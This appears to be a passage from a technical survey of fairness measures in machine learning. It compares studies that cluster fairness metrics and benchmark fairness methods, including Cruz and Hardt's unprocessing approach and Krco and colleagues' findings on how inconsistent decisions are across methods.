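Friedler and colleagues benchmarked several fairness methods on five datasets, running each method on ten random splits of the data. For two combinations of dataset and method, they examined how the measures correlated and found two clusters. One contained the ratio and the difference of selection rates. The other contained most measures that compare predictions with outcomes, such as true positive rates, true negative rates and accuracy within each group. The false omission rate was an exception and correlated with the selection rates. Friedler and colleagues recommend reporting error rates for each class along with one measure of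 selection rates, and argue that researchers should propose a new measure only if it behaves fundamentally differently from existing ones.

They were also surprised that overall accuracy correlated with the second group of fairness measures. The correlation may be partly due to how they summarize those measures, since one of their options is to average a rate over the groups of people. The average of two true positive rates measures how well the model performs, not how equally it treats people.

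Majumder and colleagues trained logistic regressions on seven datasets, with and without two methods for reducing bias, and calculated 26 measures from IBM's AIF360 toolkit for each run. They then used a clustering algorithm to group measures that ranked the runs in similar or roughly opposite order. This produced seven clusters, and they recommend testing one measure from each cluster that matters for the application.

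The measures are grouped differently in these two studies. In the earlier one, true positive rates are in a different group from selection rates. In *Fair Enough*, the gaps in selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates are all in one cluster, while the false omission rate is grouped with the overall error rate. Equivalent criteria would be grouped together in both studies, but these groupings reflect correlations, which can change with the datasets, models and methods used.

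*Fair Enough* also shows that testing one measure per cluster can go wrong. It compares older with younger people in a heart disease dataset before and after reweighing, which gives training examples different weights to balance the groups.

| Older minus younger | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | −36 points | −29 points |
| True positive rate | −11 points | +13 points |

Both measures are in the same cluster. Someone who tested only selection rates would see a modest improvement and wouldn't know that the gap in true positive rates had changed direction.

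On COMPAS, testing one measure from a different cluster would have shown the conflict between equalized odds and sufficiency. Reweighing cut the gap in true positive rates from 27 points to almost nothing and the gap in false positive rates from 19 points to 1, but the gap in false discovery rates grew from 4 points to 14 and the gap in false omission rates from 7 to 11.

Majumder and colleagues give weak examples for their argument that grouping measures by their formulas can mislead. They write that the true positive rate is one minus the false positive rate, but the two rates are conditioned on different outcomes. Their own COMPAS figures contradict the claim, because the gaps are 27 and 19 points and would be the same size if the rates were complements. They also cite a finding that predictive parity and equal false discovery rates differ when measured. Positive predictive values and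 false discovery rates are complements, so their gaps must be the same size unless someone measures them as ratios or makes a mistake. *Fair Enough* has a mistake of this kind. On the German credit data, it reports gaps of −0.077 for true positive rates and 0.077 for false negative rates, but marks one "Fair" and the other "Unfair" under a cutoff of 0.1.

Many of the 26 measures, such as entropy indices, don't reduce to the three core criteria. There is a reasonable case for clustering these by correlation, since readers of a long audit need some way to shorten it and correlation can suggest which measures to look at first. For measures that depend only on the four-cell table, however, printing the table takes less space than printing one measure per cluster and loses no information.

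### Benchmarks that hold the measure fixed

Comparing two papers' methods can be misleading even when both papers use the same criterion. Cruz and Hardt identify two common errors. Some comparisons give one method a better underlying model than another. Others compare a method that achieves exact equality between groups with one that leaves a gap, which usually allows higher accuracy.

Their solution starts with a single measure, the larger of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates. They then apply a step they call unprocessing. Suppose a fairness method produces a model with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.02, and an ordinary model has 83% accuracy and a gap of 0.20. Neither is better on both counts. Unprocessing takes the fair model's scores and chooses the cutoff for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring fairness. If the result is only 81% accurate, the ordinary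 model has better scores. The next step is to choose new cutoffs for the ordinary model that bring its gap down to 0.02, and compare the two models at that gap.

Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models on six datasets, most of them from US census surveys. In every case, taking the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy and adjusting its cutoffs by group matched or beat all the other methods at every size of gap between groups, within the margin of error. In three of the five main census tasks, the winning scores came from a model trained with a fairness method, which helped by making the scores more accurate.

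This evidence is strong for tabular data and equalized odds. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text, and the earlier legal objection to methods that use each person's group membership still applies.

The result may not carry over to other criteria in the same form. Wilms and Heitz prove that, for a wide range of fairness measures, the best possible trade-offs come from cutoffs that differ by group, however the system is built. But some criteria can require a reversed cutoff, where the bank approves people below it and refuses those above it. Wilms and Heitz cite an earlier proof that this can happen with equal positive predictive values (predictive parity) or equal false omission rates. A bank could then meet predictive parity by refusing the safest applicants in one group, and no one could tell from the fairness score.

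Even with the same measure, the gap can depend on which groups a paper compares. On the census income task, Cruz and Hardt's most accurate unprocessed model had a gap of 0.38 when they compared four racial groups and 0.16 when they compared only the two largest. More groups mean more pairs that might differ, so a paper that uses two groups will tend to report smaller gaps.

Methods with similar scores can also make different decisions. Krco and colleagues applied several fairness methods to five datasets and tuned them to reach similar accuracy and fairness. On every dataset, of the people whose decision was changed by at least one method, fewer than 9% had it changed by all of them. Decisions also varied between runs of the same method. One method changed about 19% of the decisions on the Adult dataset in an average run, but only 0.06% of people had their decision changed in all ten runs.
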